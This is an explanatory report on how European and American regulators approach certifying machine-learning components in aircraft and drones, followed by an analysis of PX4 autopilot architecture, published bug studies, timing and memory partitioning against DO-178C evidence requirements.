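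The bound also fails if the aircraft meets conditions that the test data did not represent. EASA therefore expects developers to declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they designed the network, and to show that their data cover it. For the cargo planner, the domain might specify the wind, light, rain and types of building it can handle. It would be hard to include every obstacle the aircraft could meet in a town.

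### Which applications EASA will consider

EASA also rates how much a person hands over to the machine, using AI levels from 0 to 3 that are separate from the design-assurance levels. The descriptions below follow a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, with examples added for the cargo aircraft.

| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts vibration data after a flight |
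| 1 | Helps a person who decides | Suggests a route to the remote pilot |
| 2 | Acts while a person oversees it | Flies the route while the remote pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies the route alone |

EASA's main guidance so far is Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. It covers AI levels 1 and 2, and only networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a further restriction that EASA will at first accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at IDAL A or B.

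A planner that flies the cargo aircraft alone is therefore outside this guidance because of its AI level, and probably because of its criticality too. Using reinforcement learning would be a third reason for exclusion. The maker could solve two of these problems by training the planner on labelled examples and letting a remote pilot override it. That leaves the criticality, for which EASA allows no reduction merely because the network is part of a larger system.

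EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, and it is not law. It has practical force because the agency can refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles a question for one project. By May 2023, EASA was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. An applicant with an unusual design can therefore start before the rules exist, but has to negotiate the required evidence with the agency.

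### The draft rule and Issue 03

The formal rules are still in draft. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. In response, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025.

The proposal covers data-driven AI that assists people or works with them (AI levels 1 and 2). The work builds on Issue 2, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until then, the maker of the cargo aircraft can't look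 up the exact requirements for a learned planner on a drone.

The proposed update to EASA's concept paper goes further than the agency's draft rule. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and AI level 3. These additions matter for learned flight controllers because many of them are trained with reinforcement learning and act without waiting for a person.

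*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, gives some idea of how EASA extends its method. Assurance in Issue 2 concentrates on data, while Issue 03 also covers scenarios and stored knowledge. Scenarios matter for reinforcement learning because it has no labelled examples to check. Developers would presumably have to show that the situations used to train the network are correct, complete and representative. For a drone trained in a simulator, that would mean defending the simulated gusts, motor faults and sensor errors as well as the network.

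The post also describes two sublevels of AI level 3. At level 3A, a person supervises from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert, while at level 3B nobody is involved. EASA proposes that an independent oversight system could supervise in place of a person. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor overrides an unverified component, though agreeing on how good the monitor has to be is harder than accepting the idea of one.

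Another proposal, in Issue 03, could lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI system with a proven net safety benefit, subject to a minimum level and a decision by an EASA board. Certification normally considers only what happens when a system fails, not the accidents it prevents. The reduction is not available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A cargo planner might well prevent more accidents than it causes, but would be unlikely to get the reduction for flights over a town.

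In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. Applied to drones, this position would allow a planner that suggests routes but little else. Better evidence could answer the association's concerns about the technology's maturity, but not its demand that a person always bear ultimate responsibility.

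Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning, but it is a draft and doesn't provide an accepted route to approval. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport* finds that existing rules offer no adequate means of compliance for reinforcement learning and proposes new requirements. A developer with a network trained this way can use Issue 03 to prepare for a discussion with EASA, but cannot yet claim compliance by following it.

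### The FAA starts from individual projects

The FAA has avoided starting with general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours existing certification processes wherever they work and new methods only where they clearly don't. It also starts with frozen networks, which it calls learned AI, rather than networks that keep learning in service.

The roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions and moving in small steps, and it treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. This gives the maker of an uncrewed cargo aircraft only limited help, because an aircraft without passengers can still crash into people on the ground.

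When an applicant wants to use something the rules did not anticipate, the FAA can record an agreed method of compliance for that project in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for its recommended cruise level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose the function because a bad suggestion has little effect as long as a pilot reviews it. That limited effect put the function at level D.

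According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating domain, the data and training procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

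The Collins project shows that the FAA is willing to certify a neural network if the applicant explains it well and a failure would have only minor consequences. It is much weaker evidence that the FAA would certify a planner that acts on its own output. Level D does not require the low-level requirements and traceability that a network cannot supply, so the FAA did not have to decide what could replace them. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still finds uncertainty about how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance.

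### Overarching properties

One possible replacement would drop most of the prescribed steps. The FAA and NASA are considering an approach in which developers argue that a product has three overarching properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely express what the product should do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
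- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The forgotten bench-testing shortcut from the coverage example would violate innocuity. Errors in the requirements, which worry Rushby most, would violate intent.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tries the approach on a demanding case. The study was done for the FAA but does not represent the agency's policy. Its hypothetical aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. After touchdown, neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it is pointing, and the flight management system steers accordingly. The researchers assumed level A so that the example would test their arguments properly.

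They wrote each property as a claim resting on premises, each of which needs its own evidence. To support correctness, for example, they require separate data for development and for the final check, because developers who could see the final test data might tune the network to do well on those examples only. They also require checks on the trained network and again on the version installed in the aircraft.

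Innocuity was harder to show, because engineers can't point to a part of a network that no requirement calls for, as they can in ordinary code. Paul and colleagues decided instead to identify every way the network could contribute to harm and to require a remedy for each. Some remedies concern the network itself. For example, to guard against poor robustness, they require training data that include all known non-adversarial variations that could change the output, such as different lighting.

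Checks outside the network have to catch other errors. A network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen, and nothing inside it can reveal the mistake. The researchers therefore used three camera systems and required the flight management system to announce a failure when all three corrections disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues had similarly needed two dissimilar networks and a monitor at level C.

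Comparing outputs does not help when all the networks are wrong in the same way. If snow covers the centre line and a tyre track looks like the line, all three cameras may lead to the same bad correction. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. Their argument for innocuity is only as good as that list, and a set of proofs is similarly limited to the properties that engineers thought to prove.

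The approach would at least let the cargo aircraft's maker argue for the planner through overarching properties and certify the conventional software under DO-178C, a practical split that Paul and colleagues call hybrid certification. The planner's argument could then rely on the conventional software to catch certain errors, provided someone had verified that it does.

### A joint standard, still in draft

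Applicants would prefer to make the same case to American and European regulators. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard uses the W-shaped process and adds a layer for machine learning between ARP4754B and DO-178C without changing either.

The central unit is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Developers write separate requirements for the constituent and verify it as a whole before and after installation. For a camera-based planner, it would include the software that crops and scales the images. Including that software makes sense because a small scaling error can ruin the output of a good network.

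The first issue covers only IDAL C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for A and B.

Publication has also slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA that same month, gave a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027.

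So a developer who trains an inner-loop controller by reinforcement learning will have to wait for a gap analysis and then for someone to fill the gaps. Even then, the controller would need a design-assurance level that the first issue does not cover.

### Should regulators judge the process or the network?

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. Two teams can follow the same process and get different networks, because training usually starts from random weights. One network may turn the aircraft the wrong way in a situation that the other handles well.

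The FAA prefers applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the deployed model and show that the model meets them. It has described six such characteristics, and the table shows how they apply to the small flight controller with 15 inputs and four motor commands.

| Characteristic | What the developers would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the motor commands match the expected ones in the data |
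| Behaviour | What the controller does inside its operating domain, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How large its errors are likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | How good its calculated output is, in statistical terms |
| Sensitivity | How much the commands change when an input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

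A sensitivity requirement could have exposed the Boeing network's abrupt switch from a hard left turn to a right turn. The six measurements fit controllers trained by reinforcement learning less well, because these have no table of expected motor commands. Their developers would first have to find something to compare them with.

The best argument for a process standard is that testing the finished network cannot show that its failure rate is very low, while a good process can remove the causes of failures that no test would reveal. Dmitriev and colleagues improved their runway-sign network by correcting labels and adding images, and a requirement to check labels would have caught some of the labelling errors earlier. There is also a commercial argument that if both authorities accepted a common standard for machine learning, as they do DO-178C, manufacturers might not have to certify the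 same product twice.

But Rushby's rationale for assurance work may not hold for a network. He argues that making imperfection less likely also limits the probability of failure. Paul and colleagues do not expect any network to be completely accurate in an open environment. If P(imperfect) is therefore close to 1, Rushby's limit barely constrains the failure rate. The exception would be a small network that engineers can check by proof over its whole input range.

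For most networks, this supports the FAA's view that process evidence alone is not enough. But the FAA's own method would not be sufficient for level A either, because the measurements would need far more data than anyone can collect. A sound case would need both process evidence and measurements, and probably equipment around the network to catch the remaining errors.

The FAA and EASA may still settle this question themselves. Their leaders have agreed to regular reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026).

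### Has anything been approved?

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first would likely be a system that warns pilots when they may overrun the runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities lists guidance, a draft rule and research among its recent activities, but no approved product.

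In the United States, the Collins issue paper is the clearest formal acceptance so far, though it approves a method of showing compliance, not an aircraft carrying the system. Both likely European candidates are warning or detection systems, so approving either would still fall far short of allowing a network to choose a path or command motors.

### When a European drone needs DO-178C

Most drones are exempt from certification. European rules put the simplest flights in an "open" category, for drones under 25 kg that stay within the remote pilot's sight, below 120 m and away from crowds. These flights need no authorisation, and the drone's maker needs no DO-178C evidence. A researcher can fly a home-built PX4 drone with a neural network commanding the motors, as long as the drone stays well away from other people and a pilot can intervene.

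Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, where the operator usually does a specific operations risk assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. The operator starts with a ground-risk score based on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below, and may subtract points for precautions such as a parachute. The operator then combines the result with the risk of meeting other aircraft to get the SAIL, which determines how much evidence the operation needs.

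SORA's target rate for loss of control is roughly 10⁻² per flight hour at SAIL II, 10⁻³ at SAIL III, and ten times lower at each level after that. The table applies SORA 2.5 to low-level flights away from airports. The last column uses the rule that showing a rate below λ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3/λ failure-free hours.

| Operation | Ground risk | SAIL | Target per flight hour | Failure-free test hours |
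|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg quadcopter out of sight over farmland | 3 | II | 10⁻² | 300 |
| Same quadcopter over a town | 5 | IV | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 500 kg cargo aircraft over the town, with one point off for a parachute | 6 | V | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Same cargo aircraft without the parachute | 7 | VI | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |

These targets cover loss of control from every cause, including pilot error, so they are looser than EASA's limits for a single catastrophic failure condition.

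For the quadcopter over farmland, 300 hours of testing takes a few weeks with a handful of drones. Testing could realistically show that a learned controller meets such a target without anyone understanding its weights. Thirty thousand hours is feasible for a company with a large fleet. The cargo aircraft again needs too many hours for testing alone to be practical.

The design rules follow the same progression. At the lowest SAILs, the national authority relies largely on the operator's declarations. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the drone's design through a lighter procedure than type certification. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, and developers must follow a standard the authority accepts for any software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. DO-178C is the obvious choice. EASA's special condition for light drones sets the airworthiness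 requirements the evidence must meet.

The same copy of PX4 can therefore be acceptable in a field but lack essential evidence in a town, where the quadcopter's SAIL is two levels higher. Permission to fly at a low SAIL does not imply that anyone has examined the software. The authority has accepted the operation because a crash there is unlikely to hurt anybody.

### American drones: flight tests and declarations

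In the United States, most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) fly under Part 107 of the aviation regulations, which generally requires no airworthiness certificate. For some drones that do need one, the FAA created a route based on durability and reliability testing. The maker must fly the aircraft for many hours in the conditions customers will use it in, including the edges of its permitted envelope, without a failure that causes a crash or loss of control. In 2022, Matternet's M2 delivery drone became the first to receive a type certificate this way.

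The software requirements are that the maker test all software that could affect safe operation, track every change, and record defects. They don't call for low-level requirements, traceability or structural coverage, so a frozen network could comply about as easily as conventional code. However, the evidence supports only the modest failure rates that flight tests can measure. It also applies to only one version of the network, so a maker that retrains it would have to show the FAA why the earlier flights are still valid evidence.

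Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would go further. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) that fly beyond the operator's sight at or below 400 feet. Instead of obtaining a type certificate, the maker would declare that the aircraft complies with FAA-accepted industry standards. The proposal divides the ground below into five categories by population density and imposes stricter conditions over the denser ones.

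The 500 kg cargo aircraft is light enough to qualify. In the United States, its maker might then never face DO-178C as a direct legal requirement, and the evidence it needed for a learned planner would depend on which standards the FAA accepted. In Europe, the same aircraft flying over the same kind of town would need a type certificate. Its maker would have to produce development-assurance evidence for all software that could cause a crash, including PX4's conventional control loops as well as the learned planner above them.

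## How is PX4 layered, and is its inner loop verified?

If the maker of the cargo aircraft builds on PX4, it gets widely used code and good simulation tools, but not most of the evidence that DO-178C requires at level C and above. The inner loop also shares memory with nearly everything else on the flight controller, so verifying the loop alone would not be enough.

### The board, the modules and the message bus

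PX4 runs on a flight controller, a small circuit board with a microcontroller, motion sensors and connections to the motors. PX4's documentation describes two typical systems, one with only a flight controller and one that adds a companion computer for heavier tasks such as vision. One board that PX4 supports has 2 MB of RAM, two barometers and three sensor units that each combine a gyroscope with an accelerometer. The spare sensors help if one fails, but they don't protect against a software error because they all feed the same computer.

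Most flight controllers run NuttX, an open-source real-time operating system that decides which program gets the processor next. PX4 runs on top of it as a set of modules and links between them. From the bottom up, the main parts are:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Drivers | Read the sensors and send commands to the motors |
| uORB | Passes messages between modules |
| State estimator (EKF2) | Combines sensor readings into position, velocity and attitude |
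| Controllers | Run the position, velocity, attitude and body-rate loops, then the mixer |
| Navigator | Turns a stored mission into position setpoints |
| Commander | Manages flight modes and failsafes |
| MAVLink and ROS 2 links | Connect the ground station and the companion computer |

uORB is a publish-subscribe system. The state estimator publishes the aircraft's attitude under a fixed name, for example, and the attitude loop, the logger and the radio link all read it from there. No module needs to know which other module produced the data. According to PX4's developers, this makes it easy to replace any block, even while the system is running. That is convenient in research, but DO-178C evidence applies to one fixed configuration, so the cargo aircraft's maker would have to rule out such changes in service.

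Modules wait for new messages, so the drivers largely determine how often they run. Most motion-sensor drivers sample at 1 kHz and publish at 250 Hz, but these rates vary with the board and its settings. In a forum thread, *What is IMU sampling frequency / time in Pixhawk 4?*, one user had capped the gyroscope rate at 400 Hz and quoted a note that PX4 still reads and filters the data at the sensor's full rate, commonly 8 kHz. A measurement of the inner loop's timing therefore applies only to the board and parameters tested.

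### From a gyroscope reading to a motor command

Suppose a gust rolls the hovering aircraft to the right at 60 degrees per second, while the attitude loop is asking for no rotation. With invented but plausible numbers, PX4 would handle one reading like this:

1. The driver reads 62 degrees per second from the gyroscope. PX4 applies the stored calibration, which takes off 1.5, and subtracts an estimated bias of 0.5. That leaves 60.
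2. A notch filter removes vibration in a narrow band of frequencies, usually from the motors, and a low-pass filter removes fast noise.
3. PX4 works out how quickly the filtered rate is changing and filters the result again, because taking differences amplifies noise.
4. The body-rate loop finds an error of 60 degrees per second, or 1.05 radians per second. With a gain of 0.15, this gives a torque command of −0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. The loop adds a term for the accumulated error, which PX4 limits so that it can't build up indefinitely, and a damping term based on step 3.
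5. The mixer, which PX4 also calls control allocation, limits the command and converts it into motor commands: faster on the right, slower on the left.
6. An output driver sends these to the motors' speed controllers.

The bias in step 1 normally comes from the state estimator. If the estimator overestimated the bias by 5 degrees per second, the body-rate loop would roll a level aircraft at 5 degrees per second until the attitude loop reacted to the tilt. Verification of the inner loop therefore has to include at least part of the estimator.

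Every step also adds delay. PX4's filter-tuning guide lists filters, soft sensor mountings and software processing among the causes. On a Pixhawk, a common type of flight controller, the main motor outputs go through a separate chip that adds about 5.4 milliseconds. That is longer than the 4 milliseconds between readings at 250 Hz, and the aircraft in the example rolls a further third of a degree during that delay. Because the delay is roughly constant, pilots can choose gains that allow for it.

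### Modes, failsafes and the companion computer

The control loops follow the setpoints supplied by the current flight mode. PX4 has modes for returning to the launch point, landing and other tasks, with rules for switching between them. An application on a companion computer can steer the vehicle by putting PX4 into Offboard mode and streaming position, velocity or attitude setpoints to it, as *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes. The messages travel over MAVLink, a compact protocol that ground stations also use, or through ROS 2, a software framework for robots.

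When PX4 detects a problem such as a lost radio link, it starts a failsafe. According to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), it first holds position by default so that a pilot can intervene. If nobody does, it takes a final action, such as returning to the launch point, landing, or shutting off the motors. The failsafe logic is part of the same firmware as the control loops and runs on the same microcontroller. It can respond to a failed sensor or a companion computer that stops sending messages, but an error that stops the firmware also stops the failsafe.

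Applications often have their own failsafes. In one example from *Uncovering Failures*, the application reacts after 20 seconds without a signal and PX4 after 60, which gives the application time to save the mission. If the application has also crashed, nothing happens for another 40 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 5 m/s covers 200 metres. This gap could occur even if both failsafes work as their developers intended.

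### What verification would require

The table sets the main kinds of DO-178C evidence against what PX4 has.

| Evidence | DO-178C from level C upwards | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detailed enough to turn straight into code | Manuals, control diagrams and parameter descriptions |
| Traceability | Links between each requirement, its code and its tests | A public history of changes, bug reports and reviews |
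| Tests | Derived from the requirements | Unit tests, simulation, simulated flights on real hardware, and flight tests |
| Coverage | Every statement, with stricter criteria at levels B and A | Hard to interpret without requirements behind the tests |
| Configuration | One identified version with its tools and settings | Every version on record, but users choose modules and settings |

PX4 does fairly well on configuration control. The project's repository holds almost 50,000 recorded changes, so anyone can find out what went into a given version. The biggest gap is in requirements, at the top of the table. PX4's control diagrams show how the body-rate loop works, but a requirement would state what the loop has to achieve. For the cargo aircraft, one requirement might be that the measured rate settles within 5% of a new setpoint in 0.3 seconds, with any permitted load and battery voltage.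 Another might specify the motor commands if a gyroscope returns a value that isn't a number. Without such requirements, a tester can check how the code behaves but can't confirm that its behavior is adequate.

PX4's developers put more weight on experience. They report millions of vehicles in use worldwide and say that continuous flight testing validates the code. Suppose a million of those vehicles each flew ten hours a year on the same version and none lost control. One year would then give ten million failure-free hours, more than any test programme for a single drone could accumulate. That would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

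DO-178C lets developers use service history as evidence only if it is relevant and complete. Drone owners run different versions of PX4 with their own changes and settings, and they don't have to report their flying hours or crashes. Their aircraft also differ from the one in question, since a 500 kg multirotor with a shifting load is not much like a small quadcopter. PX4's developers also support helicopters, airships and other unusual craft that they leave out of their regular flight tests. A large fleet supports confidence in PX4, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without records of hours and failures.

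The cargo aircraft's maker could write the missing requirements afterwards, since DO-178C has provisions for previously developed software. The body-rate loop is a good candidate because it is short and its mathematics is well understood. But the filters, part of the estimator, uORB, the drivers and NuttX all affect the loop's behaviour, and each would need evidence too.

### What bug studies have found

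Bug studies give some idea of what such work might uncover. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 569 bugs that developers had fixed, 201 in PX4 and 368 in ArduPilot, the other big open-source autopilot. It classed 168 as specific to drones, including 65 in PX4.

Several of the PX4 bugs were in the control chain. In one, developers forgot to check the velocity setpoint against its limits after the last calculation, and the drone flew away. PX4 had 1,306 parameter limits at the time, so there were many chances to forget a check. In another bug, developers miscalculated the mixer's tables, so correct torque commands produced wrong motor commands. A requirement and a test derived from it would probably catch either kind of error.

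*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined 215 bugs from 2016 to 2019 in the same two autopilots. Mishandled sensor failures made up 20% of the bugs but 40% of those that caused crashes. In an ArduPilot example, the motion sensors fail less than 2 metres above the ground during a landing. The software detects the failure and switches to flying home by GPS, which is sensible at normal heights. Near the ground, however, GPS is too imprecise for a change of altitude, and the aircraft crashes. Finishing the landing would have been safer.

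Such errors are hard to find by testing because a failure can occur at any moment. Taylor and colleagues calculate that a drone with seven sensors has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations of failures. At a thousand time steps per second, that gives about 127,000 cases for every second of flight. They therefore used a simulator to switch off sensors mainly around moments when the autopilot changes mode, such as the end of a landing. They found ten previously unknown bugs in the two autopilots, two of which developers had confirmed when the paper appeared.

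*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* also found that bugs were common and often severe in both PX4 and ArduPilot, even though their developers followed rigorous practices. In its simulations, sensor bugs were more frequent and more serious than the public bug reports suggested. Monthly scans of ArduPilot with the code-checking tool Coverity identified 889 defects in the four years to 2019, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025).

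These counts show that errors that could crash an aircraft remained after years of flying and code review. They don't show that PX4 is worse than certified software, which also has bugs, because manufacturers seldom publish theirs and there is no fair comparison. Most of the bugs in these studies had been found and repaired, which is a good argument for open development.

The most recent search concerns errors further up the stack. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used language models to read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, suggest logic errors and test the suggestions in a simulator. The models proposed 428 errors. The system set aside 235 because they needed hardware that the simulator lacked, then tested the other 193. After two experts had removed false alarms and duplicates, 105 previously unknown flaws remained across the two autopilots:

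- 57 in how the software handles the values in a command
- 29 where modules or stored values disagree about the current state
- 11 where the software departs from the MAVLink specification
- 8 where a safeguard does not apply when it should

One of the PX4 flaws affects missions whose altitudes are set relative to the home position. If home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, PX4 sends the aircraft to 150 metres. If the operator then moves home to a point at 110 metres, PX4 keeps the old setpoint but checks the aircraft's progress against 160 metres. The aircraft arrives at 150 metres, fails the check and may circle the waypoint indefinitely.

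Two other flaws would worry the operator of the cargo aircraft more. PX4 checks a mission against its no-fly zones when the operator uploads the mission, but does not reliably check again when the operator adds a zone, so the aircraft can fly through the new zone. A pause command also sometimes fails, because two modules can briefly have different values for the flight mode. PX4 switches to Hold, but the aircraft continues to the next waypoint. A remote pilot who has paused the flight because of a crane ahead might see Hold on the screen and not realise that the aircraft is still moving.

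None of these three flaws is in the inner loop, but this is weak evidence that the loop is correct, because Liang and colleagues began their search from MAVLink commands and followed their effects through the code. Such a search mostly leads to mission handling and is unlikely to find a mistake in a gyroscope filter.

### Proofs and timing bounds

Engineers have formally verified at least one complete program for drones. Becker, Neumair and colleagues built a parachute system with its own microcontroller for small multirotors (*Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System*, 2015). They checked all of the code on that microcontroller with bounded model checking, in which a tool searches every possible execution up to a set length for a violation. They designed the program to be small enough for the tool to check.

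PX4 is much larger. Wang and colleagues counted about 609,000 lines of code, while Taylor and colleagues counted more than 6 million. The difference may come from libraries and other bundled code, and any verification effort would first have to define which code it covers. Proving properties of the body-rate loop alone is more realistic than verifying all of PX4 as a single program, but the proof would have to assume that the loop's inputs arrive on time and that no other module changes its data.

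The assumption about time needs separate evidence. In *End-to-end Analysis and Design of a Drone Flight Controller*, Cheng, West and Einstein (2018) ported Cleanflight, another open-source flight controller, to Quest, a research operating system. They derived limits on how long a sensor reading could take to affect the motors, and the delays they measured stayed within those limits. Their result depends on how Quest schedules its programs, so it doesn't carry over to PX4 on NuttX.

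PX4's documentation gives typical update rates but not worst-case times. Worst cases are hard to calculate on modern microcontrollers, partly because caches, which are small, fast memories, speed up most calculations but make the time for any particular one less predictable. PX4's tuning guide also warns that setting a high gyroscope rate "can starve other processes" and describes 2 kHz as close to the limit for less powerful boards.

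It is less clear how much delay matters. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) suggests that delays of more than about 0.5 milliseconds can destabilise a 250 Hz loop, but this looks too strict as a general rule for multirotors. A delay of d seconds shifts a correction at frequency f by 360 × f × d degrees. If a loop has to correct disturbances at up to 10 Hz, the shift is at most 1.8 degrees for a 0.5-millisecond delay and about 19 degrees for the 5.4-millisecond delay from the Pixhawk's output chip. Drones with well-chosen gains fly with the larger delay. A delay that is usually short but occasionally very long is more dangerous, because the gains can't be tuned for it and a few test flights may not reveal it.

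### One memory for every module

The other assumption, that no module changes another's data, fails on a typical PX4 board. PX4's architecture guide states that all modules run in a single address space, so any module can write to any part of memory.

If the logging module has a buffer for 100 numbers and a bug makes it write 101, the last number overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Suppose that is the body-rate loop's gain of 0.15, and the new value is zero. The loop then stops responding to errors in the rotation rate, and the aircraft tips over even if the loop's code has been fully proved correct. A bug in the MAVLink link, a camera trigger or a neural network added to the firmware can have the same effect.

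DO-178C deals with this through partitioning. According to *System-Level Safety and Certification Implications of Using Linux in Airborne Avionics* (2026), developers can give each software component its own hardware or separate components that share a computer. Components that share a computer must not alter one another's code, data or input and output, or disturb one another's timing. If developers can't show this, all the software on the computer needs the level of its most critical component. The software that separates the components also needs that level.

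Under this rule, if the cargo aircraft's inner loop needs level B, so do the logger, the radio link and every driver on the flight controller. The maker can reduce the added work by removing modules, which PX4's build system allows, but it can't remove the operating system or uORB.

NuttX's normal flat build puts the operating system and all applications in one address space. Apache NuttX's *NuttX Protected Build* describes a protected build, in which applications run with fewer privileges and can't write to the operating system's memory. The processor enforces this with a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks each access against a short list of permitted regions. But according to Apache NuttX's *Memory Configurations*, the operating system and the applications each still have a flat address space. A logger and a body-rate loop that are both on the application side can therefore still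 overwrite each other's memory.

*RVDebloater* (2026) notes that memory protection units typically support only 8 to 16 regions, and many ARM microcontrollers have 8. This limit is part of the problem because PX4 has far more modules. An operating system could reload the regions each time it switches modules, but NuttX's protected build uses them only to separate the operating system from the applications.

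Full separation in NuttX requires a memory management unit, which larger processors have and typical flight-controller chips lack. The options compare as follows:

| System | What a faulty module can overwrite | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| NuttX flat build | Everything | Any supported microcontroller |
| NuttX protected build | Other applications, but not the operating system | Memory protection unit |
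| NuttX kernel build | Its own memory and anything deliberately shared | Memory management unit |
| ARINC 653 system | Its own partition | Usually a memory management unit |

Moving PX4 to a larger processor doesn't solve the problem by itself. On Linux, for example, PX4 runs as a single process, so its modules still share memory. PX4's developers say separate address spaces would take "minimal effort" and name the parts that would have to change, including uORB and the parameter system. That may be true of the programming, but the maker of a certified aircraft would also need evidence that the separation works, including evidence for the operating system that enforces it.

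### Fixed time windows

ARINC 653 is the avionics industry's standard for operating systems that isolate programs from one another. Commercial products based on it include VxWorks 653 and PikeOS. Each program gets a fixed region of memory and a fixed window of processor time. In a 4-millisecond cycle, the inner loop might have the first millisecond, the state estimator the next, and the logger and radio link the rest. If the logger gets stuck in an endless loop, it uses up only its own window, and the inner loop still starts on time in the next cycle. A health monitor can then restart the logger.

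PX4 relies on task priorities instead of partitioning. NuttX interrupts a lower-priority task when a higher-priority one is ready, so a stuck low-priority logger would not normally hold up the body-rate loop, but a stuck task with a higher priority than the loop would. PX4 also saves memory by running groups of modules one after another in work queues. Modules in the same queue can't interrupt each other, so each has to finish quickly for the next to run on time. This design works as long as every module works correctly, a condition that partitioning is meant to remove.

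Newer hardware may narrow the gap in memory protection. *Flight To CHERI-UAV* (Ferraro, 2025) presents a version of PX4 and NuttX for CHERI, a processor design in which every pointer carries its own limits and the hardware blocks any access outside them. This protection works module by module and doesn't depend on a short list of memory regions. In preliminary tests on a reprogrammable chip, overhead averaged below 3%. The system had not yet been tested on real flight hardware, and it doesn't reserve processor time for each module.

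It is simpler to run the learned planner on a separate companion computer, where it can't overwrite PX4's memory or use up its processor time. The planner can still affect PX4 through the messages it sends, so the code that receives them needs to reject malformed or late ones. Within the flight controller, the inner loop still shares an address space with everything else, so an error in any layer can reach all the others, even though each layer has its own job.

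### Assured hardware and replacement software

A manufacturer that wants to keep the open-source code can add a separate verified computer to supervise it. uAvionix, which makes avionics for drones and light aircraft, does this in its George autopilot, adding a safety processor that the company describes as level C. Hionos offers Pulsar, which would replace the open-source stack.

The safety processor's design-assurance level does not apply to the flight code beside it. If PX4 or ArduPilot tips the aircraft over, the safety processor helps only if it detects the problem in time and can act without the main computer, for example by opening a parachute. The regulator might also decide that Level C is too low for the cargo aircraft over a town. But a small processor with one job is much easier to verify than a complete autopilot, as the parachute system by Becker and colleagues shows.

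Replacing the stack addresses the problem more directly. A supplier that starts from scratch can write the requirements before the code and leave out features that a certified aircraft doesn't need. But the buyer gives up PX4's large community, which has found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and depends on one company for evidence that outsiders may not be able to inspect.

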